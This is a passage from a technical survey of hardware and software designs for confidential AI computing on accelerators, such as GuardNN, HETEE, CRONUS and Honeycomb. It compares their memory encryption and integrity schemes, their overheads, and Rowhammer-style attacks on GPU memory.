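ResNet had the highest overhead in every version. In the preprint, Hua and colleagues blamed how a design tool scheduled the memory accesses of one type of layer. In the published paper, they attributed the overhead mainly to the encryption engines, which could not always keep up, and reported that a fourth engine would lower the maximum overhead from 3.1% to 1.9%. The measurements fit the second explanation well, because ResNet's overhead rose steadily as they added multipliers, and more multipliers need data faster.

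Starting a session took 23.1 milliseconds for the key exchange, plus 2.2 milliseconds (GoogleNet) to 43.3 milliseconds (VGG) to import the weights. Importing a picture then took 0.1 milliseconds, and exporting the result took 0.01 milliseconds. Both are negligible for VGG, which needs about 111 milliseconds per picture on the 8-bit version with 512 multiplier blocks. Signing a result took another 4.8 milliseconds.

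The prototype has 21,800 lines of code, of which 9,000 are for the original accelerator, 8,300 for the memory protection and 4,500 for the microcontroller's firmware. This is far fewer than the 300,000 lines of Gdev, the driver used in HIX. Hua and colleagues expect a full-size chip to need more, in the tens or hundreds of thousands of lines.

The prototype encrypts memory but doesn't detect changes to it, so these overheads are for confidentiality only. Remote users also could not verify which circuit a Xilinx FPGA contained, so Hua and colleagues treat the prototype mainly as a demonstration that the design works. Keeping the slowdown small took three encryption engines, each of which added 8.2% to the accelerator's logic, or about a quarter in total. Hua and colleagues estimate that engines built into a chip like Google's first TPU would add only 0.3% to its area.

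### Why the argument fails on a programmable chip

Forward always does the same kind of work, but a GPU kernel can be any program. Even if a GPU encrypted everything it wrote outside the chip under the user's key, a malicious host could still launch a kernel that reads one bit of the scan, runs for a second if the bit is 1, and stops at once if it is 0. The host could learn the bit by timing the kernel, and could repeat this for the rest of the scan.

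A programmable accelerator therefore has to verify the programs it runs, for the same reason a CPU enclave does. Graviton does this with authenticated launches and fingerprints of the code, but it needs a trusted runtime to issue them. A manufacturer could instead limit a GPU to approved kernels with constant running times. This would preserve GuardNN's argument but make the GPU much less useful, since developers often write new kernels for new models.

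### Designs for language models

GuardAIn, by Dhar and colleagues, comes closest to bringing GuardNN's approach to language models. It runs on Huawei's Ascend 910A, a neural-network processor (NPU), and needs no TEE in the host. Because the Ascend is programmable, they had to verify the computation, which they did by changing the chip's firmware.

The model's owner and the data's owner each agree on a separate key with the NPU. The host loads the encrypted model and data and sends the NPU a start command. The NPU first removes the host's access to the memory that holds them, then checks the program, decrypts everything and runs the model. Before restoring the host's access, it encrypts the result under the data owner's key and clears the input. Unlike GuardNN, this design leaves the weights unencrypted in the NPU's memory while the model runs.

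The NPU checks the program by comparing the host's list of tasks with what the owners approved. Each task points to a small program for one step, such as a matrix multiplication. The model's owner computes a MAC for each of these small programs and another for their order. The data's owner then authenticates the order and the addresses where the host has placed them. If the host has added, replaced or rearranged any, the check fails and the NPU stops.

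With inputs of about 2,000 tokens, protection slowed inference by 0.91% for GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters and by 0.028% for a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion. The overhead is low because the NPU decrypts the model only once per session. Decrypting new input takes on the order of 100 microseconds, while the computation takes milliseconds. Unlike GuardNN, GuardAIn does not protect against timing leaks, because Dhar and colleagues exclude side channels. The host can still see the model's structure, although the owner can replace the layer names with random text.

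*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that GuardNN's signed results reveal tampering only after the computation has finished. WADJET puts a gate between the processor and an unmodified accelerator, and the gate lets a job start only if a separate, trusted board has approved it. A job is one matrix multiplication, which the processor would normally set up with 12 separate writes to the accelerator's registers. The gate checks all 12 together and accepts each approval only once. In a test with a language model on an FPGA, the gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 altered copies and repeats.

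The gate adds about 10 microseconds per job, or roughly 2 milliseconds for the 210 jobs in one pass of the model. It prevents the host from running the wrong computation, but it doesn't encrypt the data in memory, so keeping a prompt secret would require additional protection.

Two other recent designs keep some trust in the CPU. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SecNPU*, call their design "CPU-decoupled", but users must still trust the CPU chip. The design saves time by removing the CPU from routine memory checks, and in simulation it ran protected inference 1.51 times as fast as a design in which the CPU handles all security. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FlexServe*, protect language models on mobile devices, using a trusted monitor on the CPU to switch the NPU between ordinary and protected use. Xuan, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators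 via Hardware-Software Co-Design*, trust only the accelerator chip, as in GuardNN, but they work on reducing the overhead of memory protection, not on the instructions a host may issue.

A specialised chip also has to compete with GPUs that already have a confidential mode. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), this mode slows most language-model queries on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs by less than 7%, and barely slows large models. GuardNN could therefore offer little gain in speed. It does have fixed timing, which those GPUs don't provide, but this would be hard to preserve for models that generate text.

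## HETEE, CRONUS and Honeycomb: isolation with existing chips

Graviton and GuardNN need new accelerators, and HIX needs a new CPU. HETEE, CRONUS and Honeycomb are designed to work with existing chips, and they put a trusted mediator between the untrusted software and the accelerator. In HETEE the mediator is a separate computer, in CRONUS it is a set of small operating systems, and in Honeycomb it is two software monitors and a program that inspects GPU code before it runs.

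In page aliasing, the host's driver maps a victim's GPU memory into an attacker's context. This attack is a good test of such a mediator because an unmodified GPU doesn't prevent it.

### HETEE: a separate computer that controls the switch

*Enabling Rack-scale Confidential Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2020) describes HETEE, a system that connects the accelerators in a server rack to a configurable PCIe switch. A small trusted computer, the security controller, configures the switch to assign each accelerator to a particular computer. The controller assigns a GPU to one of the rack's servers for ordinary work. For a protected job, it moves the GPU to a microserver, a small computer inside HETEE that runs the GPU driver and the AI software. The server's operating system then cannot detect the GPU.

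*Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (2019) describes an earlier version in which the controller runs the driver itself. A hospital that wants its scans classified first checks the controller's attestation and agrees on a key with it. The hospital then sends its encrypted program, and the host puts it in a task queue, the only interface between host and controller. The controller decrypts the program, starts it and gives it one or more GPUs. The host can add encrypted scans to the queue and collect encrypted results, but it never sends a command to a protected GPU.

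The PCIe switch stops page aliasing by blocking the host's access to the page tables of a GPU in protected use. HETEE also runs only one job on a GPU at a time, so a malicious customer has no context there that could share another job's pages.

Taking turns is safe only if the controller wipes the GPU between jobs. On an NVIDIA Titan X, the 2019 preprint reports 44 milliseconds to overwrite the 12 GB of main memory and 50 milliseconds for the threads' local memory. Registers and caches took well under a millisecond each. Software cannot reach every hidden buffer in the chip. Cutting the power clears everything but takes minutes. As a compromise, the preprint proposes combining overwriting with NVIDIA's own reset functions. However, Jiang and colleagues, who designed CRONUS, classify HETEE as needing a full power cycle between jobs, which would make it impractical for short jobs.

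Data travels unencrypted between the controller and the GPUs, so anyone who attached a PCIe analyser inside the box could read it. HETEE therefore assumes a tamper-resistant enclosure. The preprint suggests electronic locks, a wire mesh over the circuits, and a mechanism that burns out the circuits when somebody opens the case. These are established techniques, but the prototype was an ordinary server without them.

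That prototype had four Tesla M40 GPUs and an FPGA board as the controller. No NVIDIA driver was available for the board's Arm processor, so the board sent the decrypted data back to the host, which ran the GPU software. The prototype was therefore useful for measuring speed but provided no protection. Across six image classifiers, throughput fell by an average of 12.34% for inference and 9.87% for training, and the delay for a single inference task rose by 121.4%. Sending data back through the host, which a real HETEE would avoid, accounted for 14.6% of that delay.

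Zhu, Hou and colleagues later built the rack version in hardware and report much lower overheads for the 152-layer classifier ResNet152, at most 2.17% for inference and 0.95% for training. These figures probably understate the slowdown for small networks. In the earlier prototype, with 16 images per batch on one GPU, ResNet152 lost 7% of its throughput, while the eight-layer AlexNet lost 40%.

The preprint estimates that the extra equipment for eight GPUs costs $2,779, which covers a controller, two switch chips and circuit boards but not the tamper-resistant enclosure. At the prices it quotes, that adds 4% to the cost of eight Tesla V100s, or 17% to the cost of eight of the much cheaper Tesla P4s.

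Papers disagree about how much software HETEE's customers must trust. *T-Edge* (2024), which proposes a design for small edge chips, criticises a rack-scale system of this kind for including all its hardware, firmware, operating system and runtime in the TCB. *Building GPU TEEs using CPU Secure Enclaves with GEVisor* (Wu, Tian and Kim, 2023) counts HETEE's driver, runtime and AI framework as outside the TCB. Both are partly right about the published version of HETEE. A bug in one microserver's driver does not endanger the controller or another customer's job, but the microserver handles its own customer's data unencrypted, so that customer must still trust the driver.

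*Confidential Computing with Heterogeneous Devices at Cloud-Scale* (Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea across racks, using a dedicated controller in place of the TEE that older accelerators lack.

### CRONUS: one small operating system for each device

Arm's TrustZone divides a machine into a normal world, which runs the ordinary operating system, and a secure world. Hardware controllers block the normal world from accessing the secure world's memory and devices. A provider could move the GPU and its driver into the secure world, but the secure world usually runs all drivers in a single operating system. A flaw in one driver then endangers the users of every device, and a crash stops every device.

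CRONUS avoids this with S-EL2, an Arm extension that lets a small hypervisor divide the secure world into partitions. Each partition has one device and a small operating system with only that device's driver. Programs are divided the same way, so the matrix program would have one enclave in the CPU's partition and another in the GPU's. The program's security would not depend on a neural-network chip in the same machine, or on that chip's driver.

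Jiang and colleagues count 418,528 lines of code in a single operating system with all the drivers. In CRONUS, a job that uses the CPU and the GPU has to trust about 65,000 lines in the two small operating systems, plus some 6,400 lines of shared components and the hypervisor. But most of the saving comes from deleting support for other hardware models, which the designer of a single system could also do. Leaving out the driver for the neural-network chip saves only 901 lines.

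If the host tries to alias a page of matrix A by writing to the GPU's page tables, TrustZone's device controller blocks the write. The host also supplies the small operating systems, so it could supply one that maps the page into an attacker's enclave. The user can detect this by checking the attestation report, which contains a fingerprint of each system. At startup, the host gives the hypervisor a description of the machine's devices. The hypervisor rejects descriptions with overlapping address ranges and fixes the accepted one until the next restart, much as HIX's lockdown fixes the PCIe routing.

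Isolation between customers who share the GPU depends on the driver in the GPU's partition. In *Honeycomb*, Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) object that GPU drivers are complex and that even the drivers' isolation features have had vulnerabilities.

#### Calls that don't wait

Dividing a program between partitions could make it very slow. For the matrix program, the CPU enclave has to call the GPU enclave to copy A and B, launch the kernel and copy C back. If these are ordinary remote calls, each one takes at least four switches between execution modes to reach the GPU enclave and four more to return.

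CRONUS uses streaming calls instead. The CPU enclave writes its calls into a buffer in secure memory that both enclaves share, and adds one to a request counter for each call. A thread in the GPU enclave runs the calls in order and adds one to a progress counter after each. The CPU enclave continues with other work until it needs the matrix C, then waits for the two counters to match. The calls never pass through memory the host can reach, so the host cannot drop, repeat or reorder them, and CRONUS does not need HIX's encrypted requests and acknowledgements.

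#### Recovering from a crash

Shared memory creates a new danger when a partition fails, because the host could crash the GPU's partition and replace it with a malicious one while the CPU enclave is still writing secrets to the shared buffer. CRONUS therefore first cancels every mapping of memory shared with the failed partition. If the CPU enclave tries to use the buffer again, the access causes a fault that notifies the enclave of the failure. The hypervisor then has the device and the shared memory cleared before it starts a new operating system in the partition. Other partitions keep running, but the user must resubmit the failed job.

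Recovery took hundreds of milliseconds, compared with about two minutes to reboot the whole machine. Jiang and colleagues measured the recovery time on an Arm simulator that could not use a real GPU, so it probably leaves out some of the time needed to clear a GPU.

#### How fast CRONUS was

For the other measurements, they emulated a four-core Arm machine on an Intel server and gave it a real NVIDIA RTX 2080. The emulator did not support S-EL2 either, so they used separate address spaces instead of partitions. Rodinia benchmark programs took less than 7.1% longer than without protection. Training four image classifiers in PyTorch took less than 0.8% longer, and operations on a simulated neural-network chip slowed by less than 2%. When several small training jobs shared the GPU, throughput was up to 63.4% higher than when they ran one after another.

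The unprotected programs ran on the same emulated machine, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But emulation slows the CPU and leaves the GPU at full speed, and the measurements exclude the real overhead of switching between partitions. The true total overhead could be higher or lower than 7.1%.

### Honeycomb: checking GPU code before it runs

Honeycomb uses AMD's confidential virtual machines and an ordinary AMD graphics card, the RX 6900 XT. The user's program runs in one virtual machine, and the GPU driver runs in another with sole access to the card. A monitor in the user's machine approves each kernel launch and encrypts data sent to the GPU. A second monitor underneath the driver intercepts everything the driver sends to the card.

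The monitor underneath the driver prevents page aliasing. The driver still writes the GPU's page tables over MMIO, but the monitor checks each write against a record of which program owns each page, and blocks any write that would give a page to a second program. This record works like Graviton's ownership table, but is kept by software on the host instead of by the GPU.

Even with correct page tables, a program could change things in its own address space that it must not, including its approved code and the arguments of its kernels. Honeycomb divides this space into four regions with different access rights, which an ordinary GPU does not enforce. Checking every memory access as the kernel runs would be slow, so a validator proves in advance that no access can leave its permitted region. Users don't have to trust the compiler, because the validator checks the kernel's machine code rather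 than its source.

#### One check instead of four million

Suppose the multiplication kernel has one thread for each entry of C. The thread for row *i* and column *j* writes four bytes at the address

*c* + 4 × (2048*i* + *j*),

where *c* is the address at which C begins. Both *i* and *j* run from 0 to 2047, so the largest offset is 16,777,212 bytes, and the last write ends exactly 16 MB after *c*. Every write is therefore safe if *c* lies in the program's private region and at least 16 MB remain between *c* and the region's end.

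The validator reconstructs formulas like this from the machine instructions and works out their limits. It lists the assumptions it must make about the arguments as preconditions, such as the one on *c*, and the monitor checks these at each launch. One comparison replaces about 4.2 million checks, one for each thread. The method suits neural networks because their matrix operations use memory in regular patterns.

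The validator also rejects kernels that read a register before writing to it, since the register might hold another program's data. Every jump must lead to a known instruction, so kernels are not allowed to compute jump destinations or modify their own code.

#### What the validator cannot prove

The validator doesn't track the values stored in memory, so its analysis fails when a kernel reads a position from memory and uses it as an address. The developer then has to add a run-time check to the kernel. Nine of the 19 programs in the SpecACCEL benchmarks needed such checks. ResNet18, the language model BERT and an edge-detection program needed none. Training a small GPT model needed 44 checks, all in sorting routines that took less than 0.02% of the running time.

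Mai and colleagues kept the validator simple because users have to trust it, so it rejects some safe code. In one program, the compiler had turned a subtraction into a single bitwise instruction that the validator could not interpret, and the team had to rewrite the source to undo the optimisation. Preconditions also take work. The GPT training program needed 1,529, although a script could generate many of them.

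Validation shows only that a kernel stays within its memory regions, not that it computes the right result. Honeycomb also leaves side channels out of scope.

#### What protection costs

Validation happens once, when a program loads. The slowest kernel took about 30 milliseconds to validate, and all the kernels for GPT training took 162 milliseconds. Launching an empty kernel then took 25.06 microseconds instead of the usual 13.15, with nearly all of the added time spent inspecting the command and very little spent on the preconditions. Round-trip copy speed between host and GPU fell from 10.63 to 2.20 GB per second, limited by how fast one CPU core could encrypt.

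Running times for 23 programs ranged from 11% shorter to 27% longer than without protection. BERT was 2% slower and GPT training was no slower. The totals hide larger effects, as three programs show:

| Program | What Honeycomb added | Seconds before | Seconds after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detection | replacement driver | 6.11 | 7.16 | 17% |
| Breadth-first search | encrypted copying | 9.82 | 13.97 | 42% |
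| Molecular dynamics (lavaMD) | run-time checks | 4.87 | 5.80 | 19% |

Breadth-first search copies 400 bytes 108,000 times, and each protected copy adds a fixed overhead. Encrypted copying made it 42% slower, yet no program was more than 27% slower overall. The replacement driver, which is simpler and usually faster than AMD's, must have made up part of the difference, so the totals understate the slowdown from protection itself. They also exclude memory encryption for the driver's virtual machine, which Mai and colleagues had not managed to combine with direct access to the GPU. For lavaMD, most of the delay came from one check in an inner loop, and moving it out of the loop removed the overhead.

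Validation also speeds up data exchange between programs that distrust each other. Since no validated kernel can write to another program's receiving buffer, Honeycomb can copy data between the programs unencrypted inside the GPU. A two-stage program that processed a 4K video frame took 679 microseconds this way, compared with 18,579 microseconds through an encrypted buffer on the host.

Honeycomb's trusted software has about 83,000 lines, roughly 50,000 of them in the Rust language runtime, while the Linux system it replaces has 1.5 million. Wu, Tian and Kim built a smaller system, GEVisor, which puts a hypervisor of about 3,800 lines between Intel SGX enclaves and an ordinary NVIDIA card, and they formally verified its security properties. GEVisor relies on the CPU's memory protection instead of encrypting the data, so it doesn't protect against someone who taps the PCIe connection. With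 GEVisor, deep-learning programs ran 13.1% slower on average and Rodinia programs 18% slower.

### Phones and edge devices

On a phone, the secret is often the neural network itself, and the attacker may control the phone's operating system. TrustZone's secure world is poorly suited to running such a network because it typically has 10 to 32 MB of memory and no access to accelerators. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a small hypervisor from Android to give a protected virtual machine sole use of the neural-network processor in an existing chip, the Rockchip RK3588S. The hypervisor grew from about 12,000 lines to 14,000, and the manufacturer's driver ran unchanged. MobileNetV1 ran 2.01% slower from request to result. A small language decoder was at first 33.88% slower because the neural-network processor repeatedly stopped to pass unsupported operations to the CPU. Grouping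 these operations reduced the overhead to 3.26%. ASGARD protects only against software attacks. Among earlier designs for Arm devices, StrongBox also uses the accelerator fully but requires changes to the most privileged firmware, while GPUReplay can run only tasks recorded beforehand. *T-Edge* extends TrustZone-based protection to edge chips that include an FPGA.

### What takes the place of new chips

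CRONUS fits the label "existing chips" least well of the three. When Jiang and colleagues published it in 2022, no commercial product supported S-EL2, and TrustZone machines had no secure connection for PCIe devices. Providers would have had to wait for new hardware, as with HIX, although Arm had already specified S-EL2.

Honeycomb runs on a commercially available GPU, the AMD RX 6900 XT, but much of the work is specific to that card. Mai and colleagues found no public description of how a driver should start it, so they recorded a normal start and studied the driver's source code to decide what the monitor should allow. They also found five security bugs in AMD's driver, since fixed, which supports their decision not to trust it. Supporting other GPUs would require repeating this work, and closed-source drivers would make it harder. Honeycomb also needs a protected path between CPU and GPU.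 If the server has no secure I/O bus, users must also trust the startup firmware, and the provider must install tamper detection, as HETEE's provider does.

HETEE requires the least of the accelerators, just a PCIe connection and the usual driver. Its weak point is the enclosure. The controller's attestation covers firmware and system software, so a customer must trust that nobody could open the box without triggering its defences. A hospital worried about intruders may accept this more readily than one that distrusts the provider's technicians.

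Such mediators are less necessary now that manufacturers sell GPUs with built-in protection. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs even encrypt the links between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. For a provider with many older accelerators, HETEE looks the most practical of the three because one controller can serve many devices of different makes. Honeycomb is more attractive where several programs have to share one GPU and pass large amounts of data to each other.

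## Whether accelerator memory must be encrypted, and what that costs

Graviton, HIX and Honeycomb don't encrypt GPU memory, though Honeycomb controls which program can use each page. GuardNN encrypts everything its accelerator writes to memory. In their survey, Wang and colleagues favor GuardNN's approach, arguing that designers underestimate physical attackers. By their count, 30 of 51 designs are exposed because they leave some memory or connection unencrypted.

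### Why the designs disagree

Volos and colleagues give two reasons for leaving Graviton's memory unencrypted. First, recent server GPUs stack their memory chips inside the GPU's package and connect them through an interposer, a layer of silicon whose very fine wiring is much harder to tap than copper traces on a circuit board. Second, encryption and integrity checks would use up memory capacity and bandwidth, both already scarce on GPUs. Volos and colleagues leave one known attack out of scope, in which whoever assembles the package hides an extra chip between the GPU and its memory.

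The packaging argument applies only to stacked memory, usually called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Many GPUs instead use GDDR memory, separate chips soldered to the board. HIX ran on one of these GPUs, the GTX 580, but excluded physical attacks on it. Honeycomb's trust in GPU memory is harder to defend. According to Wang and Oswald, Honeycomb trusts that memory for the same reason as Graviton, yet its card, the RX 6900 XT, has GDDR6 chips on the board.

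Wang and Oswald also write that "Like Graviton, HIX lacks a trusted GPU memory region", but Graviton's paper describes a protected region and a hidden region that host software cannot read or write. Wang and Oswald also say a few lines earlier that Graviton trusts the memory in the package. They probably mean that neither design encrypts GPU memory, which is correct and matches their comparison table.

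The two surveys also disagree about NVIDIA's H100. Wang and Oswald list it in their table as encrypting GPU memory, although they say in the text that the details are unclear. Wang and colleagues put it among the designs that leave stacked memory unencrypted.

### How a chip protects memory it does not trust

Secure processors usually encrypt memory in counter mode. The chip does not run the data itself through the cipher (normally AES). It encrypts a number called the counter, which produces a random-looking pad, and combines the pad with the data bit by bit:

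encrypted data = data ⊕ AES(address ‖ version number)

Here ⊕ is exclusive-or and ‖ joins two numbers into one. To read the data back, the chip computes the same pad and applies ⊕ again, which cancels the pad. The chip can compute the pad while the data is coming from memory, so decryption adds little delay.

A pad must never repeat under the same key, because an attacker could combine two pieces of data encrypted with the same pad, cancel the pad, and learn how the originals differ. The address prevents repeats between different memory locations, and the version number, which the chip increases on every write to a location, prevents repeats there over time.

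Encryption alone doesn't reveal tampering, so the chip also computes a MAC with a secret key:

MAC = H(encrypted data, address ‖ version number)

If an attacker changes a block or moves it to another address, the MAC no longer matches. Replay is still possible if the version numbers are also in external memory. An attacker can save a block with its MAC and version number, wait for the chip to overwrite them, and put all three back. They match each other, so the chip would accept the previous patient's scan in place of the current one.

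A hash tree (or Merkle tree) prevents this. The chip computes a checksum for each small group of version numbers, then a checksum for each group of checksums, and so on up to a single root, which it stores on-chip. Restoring an old version number would require changing every checksum above it, including the root, which the attacker can't reach. Checking one block can require fetching a chain of checksums from memory, so processors cache recently checked values to shorten the chain.

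### Bit flips without physical access

Access control depends on memory keeping what the chip wrote there, and Rowhammer attacks corrupt that data using only software. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, and repeatedly opening one row of cells drains charge from neighboring rows until some bits flip.

*GPUHammer* (2025) was the first demonstration on a separate graphics card. It produced eight bit flips across four memory banks of an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU with GDDR6 memory. GPUBreach then used such flips to alter GPU page tables.

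These attacks found few bits to flip. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) raised the yield on the A6000 from 16 flips per gigabyte in *GPUHammer* to about 114,000, and reached 378,000 on an A5000. Earlier attacks had opened the rows next to the target no more often than the decoy rows, which draw the memory's built-in defence away from the target's neighbours. GPUThor opens those neighbours far more often, and times the decoys to match the moments when the defence acts.

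NVIDIA's main recommended defence was error-correcting code (ECC), which stores two extra bytes for every 32. In each 16-byte piece, ECC can correct one wrong bit and detect two, but three wrong bits can look like a single error, which the GPU then "corrects" to another wrong value. Testing four banks on each of four GPUs with ECC off, Lin and colleagues found 387 places where two bits flipped together and two places where three did.

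They then switched on the A6000's ECC and caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour. Each error makes the GPU unusable until somebody resets it. They also gained full control of the host. Finding suitable bits took four days, and the rest of the attack took less than two minutes. Even detected errors were useful to the attacker, because the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop and keeps using the corrupted page table until then. This version of the attack needs the host's IOMMU to be off, but a triple flip works with it on. NVIDIA updated its guidance in August 2026, and OSG (2026), a network that shares computing among research institutions, passed it on to its security contacts.

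Nobody has shown this attack on a GPU in confidential mode, and the GPUBreach paper by Lin and colleagues lists its effect there as unknown. But the attack threatens any design that relies on page tables in vulnerable memory.

Encrypting the page tables in counter mode would not reliably stop a Rowhammer attack, because a bit flipped in the ciphertext is also flipped in the decrypted data. A MAC would detect the change, and both papers by Lin and colleagues recommend integrity checks of this kind. A hash tree seems unnecessary against Rowhammer alone, because an attacker who can only flip scattered bits has no practical way to restore an old block with its matching MAC.

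ECC on these GPUs takes 6.25% of memory and slows programs by up to 10%. An 8-byte MAC for every 128 bytes would take the same 6.25% and detect almost any combination of bit flips, but it could not repair them.

### Is stacked memory safe?

The limited evidence so far supports Graviton's trust in packaged memory. *GPUHammer* found no bit flips on an A100, and GPUThor found none on an A30; both GPUs have HBM. GPUThor also failed on GPUs with GDDR6X and on newer GPUs with GDDR6. But GPUThor is tuned to one generation of GDDR6, so its failures might reflect a different built-in defence rather than sturdier memory.

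*ColumnDisturb* (2025) shows that a related kind of disturbance can flip bits in stacked memory. In four HBM2 chips tested outside a GPU, it caused 1.6 to 2.4 times as many bit flips as charge loss in idle cells did. However, the tests left the cells without a refresh for one to four seconds. Working memory is refreshed much more often, every 32 milliseconds in GDDR6, so the result does not demonstrate an attack on a running GPU.

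A physical attacker may not need to touch the memory. Amir (2026), in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, reports that disturbing the power supply unlocked memory that NVIDIA had disabled on that card. The attack did not steal anyone's data, but it shows that someone with physical access to the card can interfere with a chip's restrictions without opening the package. Memory encryption would offer little protection against a glitch that defeats the chip's own access checks, because the chip decrypts data for any program that passes them.

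How much protection memory needs depends on the attacker. Graviton's access control is enough against hostile host software if the memory is reliable, and adding MACs is enough if it is not. Encryption is necessary when an attacker can tap the memory's wiring, as with GDDR chips on a board. If that attacker can also write to the memory, the accelerator needs replay protection, which accounts for most of the conventional scheme's overhead.

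### Where the conventional cost comes from

Intel's memory encryption for SGX stores a 56-bit (7-byte) version number for every 64 bytes of data, a storage overhead of 11%. An 8-byte MAC for each 64-byte block adds another 12.5%, so the two together add more than 23%, not counting the integrity tree.

A 16 GB memory has about 268 million such blocks, and their version numbers alone take up 1.9 GB. Google's first TPU has only 24 MB of on-chip memory, so the version numbers must be stored in external memory. The tree is needed only because an attacker can change them there.

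A CPU can't avoid much of this overhead, since it reads and writes 64 bytes at a time in an order that depends on the program. Neural-network accelerators move data in long runs, so one message authentication code (MAC) can cover a larger block. An 8-byte MAC for every 512 bytes adds only 1.6% to the data.

The drawback of larger blocks is that the chip has to read a whole block to check any part of it. A program that needs 64 bytes from one place in memory would fetch 520 bytes instead of 72, and changing those bytes would mean reading the rest of the block to compute a new MAC. Large blocks therefore work well for matrix multiplication but badly for programs that jump around in memory, which probably include the recommendation model that looks up single entries in a big table.

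### Version numbers from a few counters

GuardNN does not store version numbers in memory. An accelerator normally writes each layer's results once, or at least the same number of times at every address, so all the addresses can share one version number. The pads still differ because the address is part of the counter.

The chip builds the version number from two small on-chip counters. One goes up with each new input, and the other resets to zero with each new input and goes up after each layer. For the hospital's second scan, the first layer's results have the version (2, 0), the second layer's (2, 1), and the third layer's (2, 2). The next scan starts at (3, 0), so no combination of address and version repeats within a session. A new session resets the counters, but it also creates a new memory key.

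Weights don't change during inference, so one constant version number is enough. During training, a third counter counts updates to the weights. The gradients, which are the corrections computed for each layer, reuse the version numbers of the corresponding results, because the two are stored at different addresses.

The number is harder for the chip to work out for reads than for writes. A layer may use results from several layers back, as ResNet's do, so the chip would have to remember which layer last wrote each address. GuardNN therefore has the host supply the number for reads, which is 1 for the second layer's results.

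If the host supplied 7 instead, the chip would apply the pad for (2, 7) to data encrypted with the pad for (2, 1). The two pads would not cancel, so the chip would get noise, which never leaves the chip unencrypted. Reusing a pad would be dangerous only during encryption, which the host's number does not affect.

With integrity protection on, a wrong version number normally fails at once because the MAC covers it. The exception is a replay in which the host restores an old block with its old MAC and also supplies the old version number, so all three match. GuardNN's signed results reveal this replay later, because the signature covers a hash of every instruction and its operands, including the version numbers the host supplied for reading. GuardNN therefore avoids the tree partly by leaving this replay for the user to detect after the result arrives.

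### The simulated TPU

The FPGA prototype had no integrity protection, so Hua and colleagues estimated the overhead of adding it by simulation. They modelled an accelerator like the first TPU, with about 64,000 multiplying units and 16 GB of DDR4 memory, and ran nine networks for inference and eight for training. They used Intel's scheme as the conventional one for comparison.

| Protection | Extra memory traffic, inference | Extra memory traffic, training | Running time, inference | Running time, training |
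|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional encryption and integrity | 35.3% | 37.8% | 1.25× | 1.29× |
| GuardNN, encryption and integrity | 2.4% | 2.3% | 1.05× | 1.07× |
| GuardNN, encryption only | not given | not given | 1.04× | 1.05× |

The GuardNN paper's text gives average running-time overheads of "1.05%" and "1.07%", but the percent signs are almost certainly misprints for ×, which would make the overheads about 5% and 7%. The chart of the same results plots running time relative to an unprotected accelerator, on a scale from 1.0 to 1.4. The paper also lists a factor of 1.05 for the network VGG and calls it a 5% overhead.

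The comparison with encryption alone also suggests that the figures are factors rather than percentages. As percentages, they would mean that adding integrity checks and 2.4% more traffic slows inference by only 0.01 percentage points, which is less believable than the one-point difference they give as factors.

GuardNN's remaining extra memory traffic is close to the 1.6% that MACs alone should add for 512-byte blocks. The larger saving comes from avoiding traffic for version numbers and the tree. But about four of the five percentage points of slowdown remain without integrity checks, so encryption accounts for most of GuardNN's small overhead.

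This result is for a chip with slow memory by current standards. Hua and colleagues calculate that 344 small AES engines would match the first TPU's memory bandwidth of 272 Gb/s and add 1.8% to its power use, or a little over 1 watt. An H100's memory is roughly a hundred times as fast, and enough of these engines to match it would use more than 100 watts, although newer manufacturing would lower this considerably. Volos and colleagues' worry about overhead is therefore more reasonable for a large GPU than the simulation suggests.

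Text generation would probably make the choice of scheme matter more. When a language model with 8 billion one-byte weights serves a single conversation, the chip reads about 8 GB for each token. Seven-byte version numbers and 8-byte MACs on 64-byte blocks would add 1.9 GB if the chip had to fetch them all. With fixed version numbers and 512-byte blocks, it would fetch only 125 MB of MACs. Hua and colleagues did not simulate text generation.

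### Other ways to save version numbers

*MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) describes the general idea behind GuardNN's memory protection. In this design, later spelled MGX, each accelerator calculates version numbers from information it already has about its own progress. Any method of calculating them is acceptable if it never repeats a version number for writes to the same address and, on a read, produces the number used for the latest write to that address.

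These conditions allow completely irregular reads, because reads don't change the version number. They also allow writes in any order under one version number, provided that each address is written only once. This should suit a language model's key-value cache, which stores data about earlier tokens, because the model fills each position once per conversation.

*MGX* reports an overhead below 1% for neural networks, compared with 20–30% for the conventional scheme. The conventional figure agrees well with the later GuardNN simulation. MGX also works for a video decoder and a genome-alignment chip. Unlike GuardNN, it also generates the version numbers for reads on the chip, so it doesn't depend on the host for them.

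TNPU protects neural processors that share memory with the CPU. It divides data into tiles and gives each tile one version number. With 1 MB tiles, a 16 GB memory would need about 16,000 version numbers, which take up 131 KB, instead of 268 million. Wang and Oswald explain that software on the host CPU manages these numbers in a table in the CPU's secure memory, and that a hash tree protects the table. But Wang and colleagues list the numbers as stored on the chip without a tree. If Wang and Oswald's more detailed account is right, TNPU makes the tree very small but does not remove it, and its users have to trust the CPU.

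GPUs need different methods because a kernel can write anywhere, in pieces of various sizes. Common Counters relies on GPU programs often writing large areas evenly. When every block in a 128 KB segment has been written the same number of times, the GPU can use one on-chip counter for the segment instead of 1,024 separate ones. Matrix A from the earlier example fills 128 segments, so after the first copy its version numbers would shrink from 1 MB to 512 bytes. If a kernel then changes only part of a segment, the GPU must return to separate counters and a tree for that segment.

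PSSM and Plutus keep the integrity tree but store less metadata. They follow the GPU's division of memory into 128-byte blocks and 32-byte sectors. A group of sectors shares a 32-bit counter, and each sector has its own counter of only a few bits. A 7-bit counter is 2.7% of the size of a sector, while a full 64-bit version number would be 25%. Short counters run out quickly, and the GPU then has to increment the shared counter and re-encrypt the whole group.

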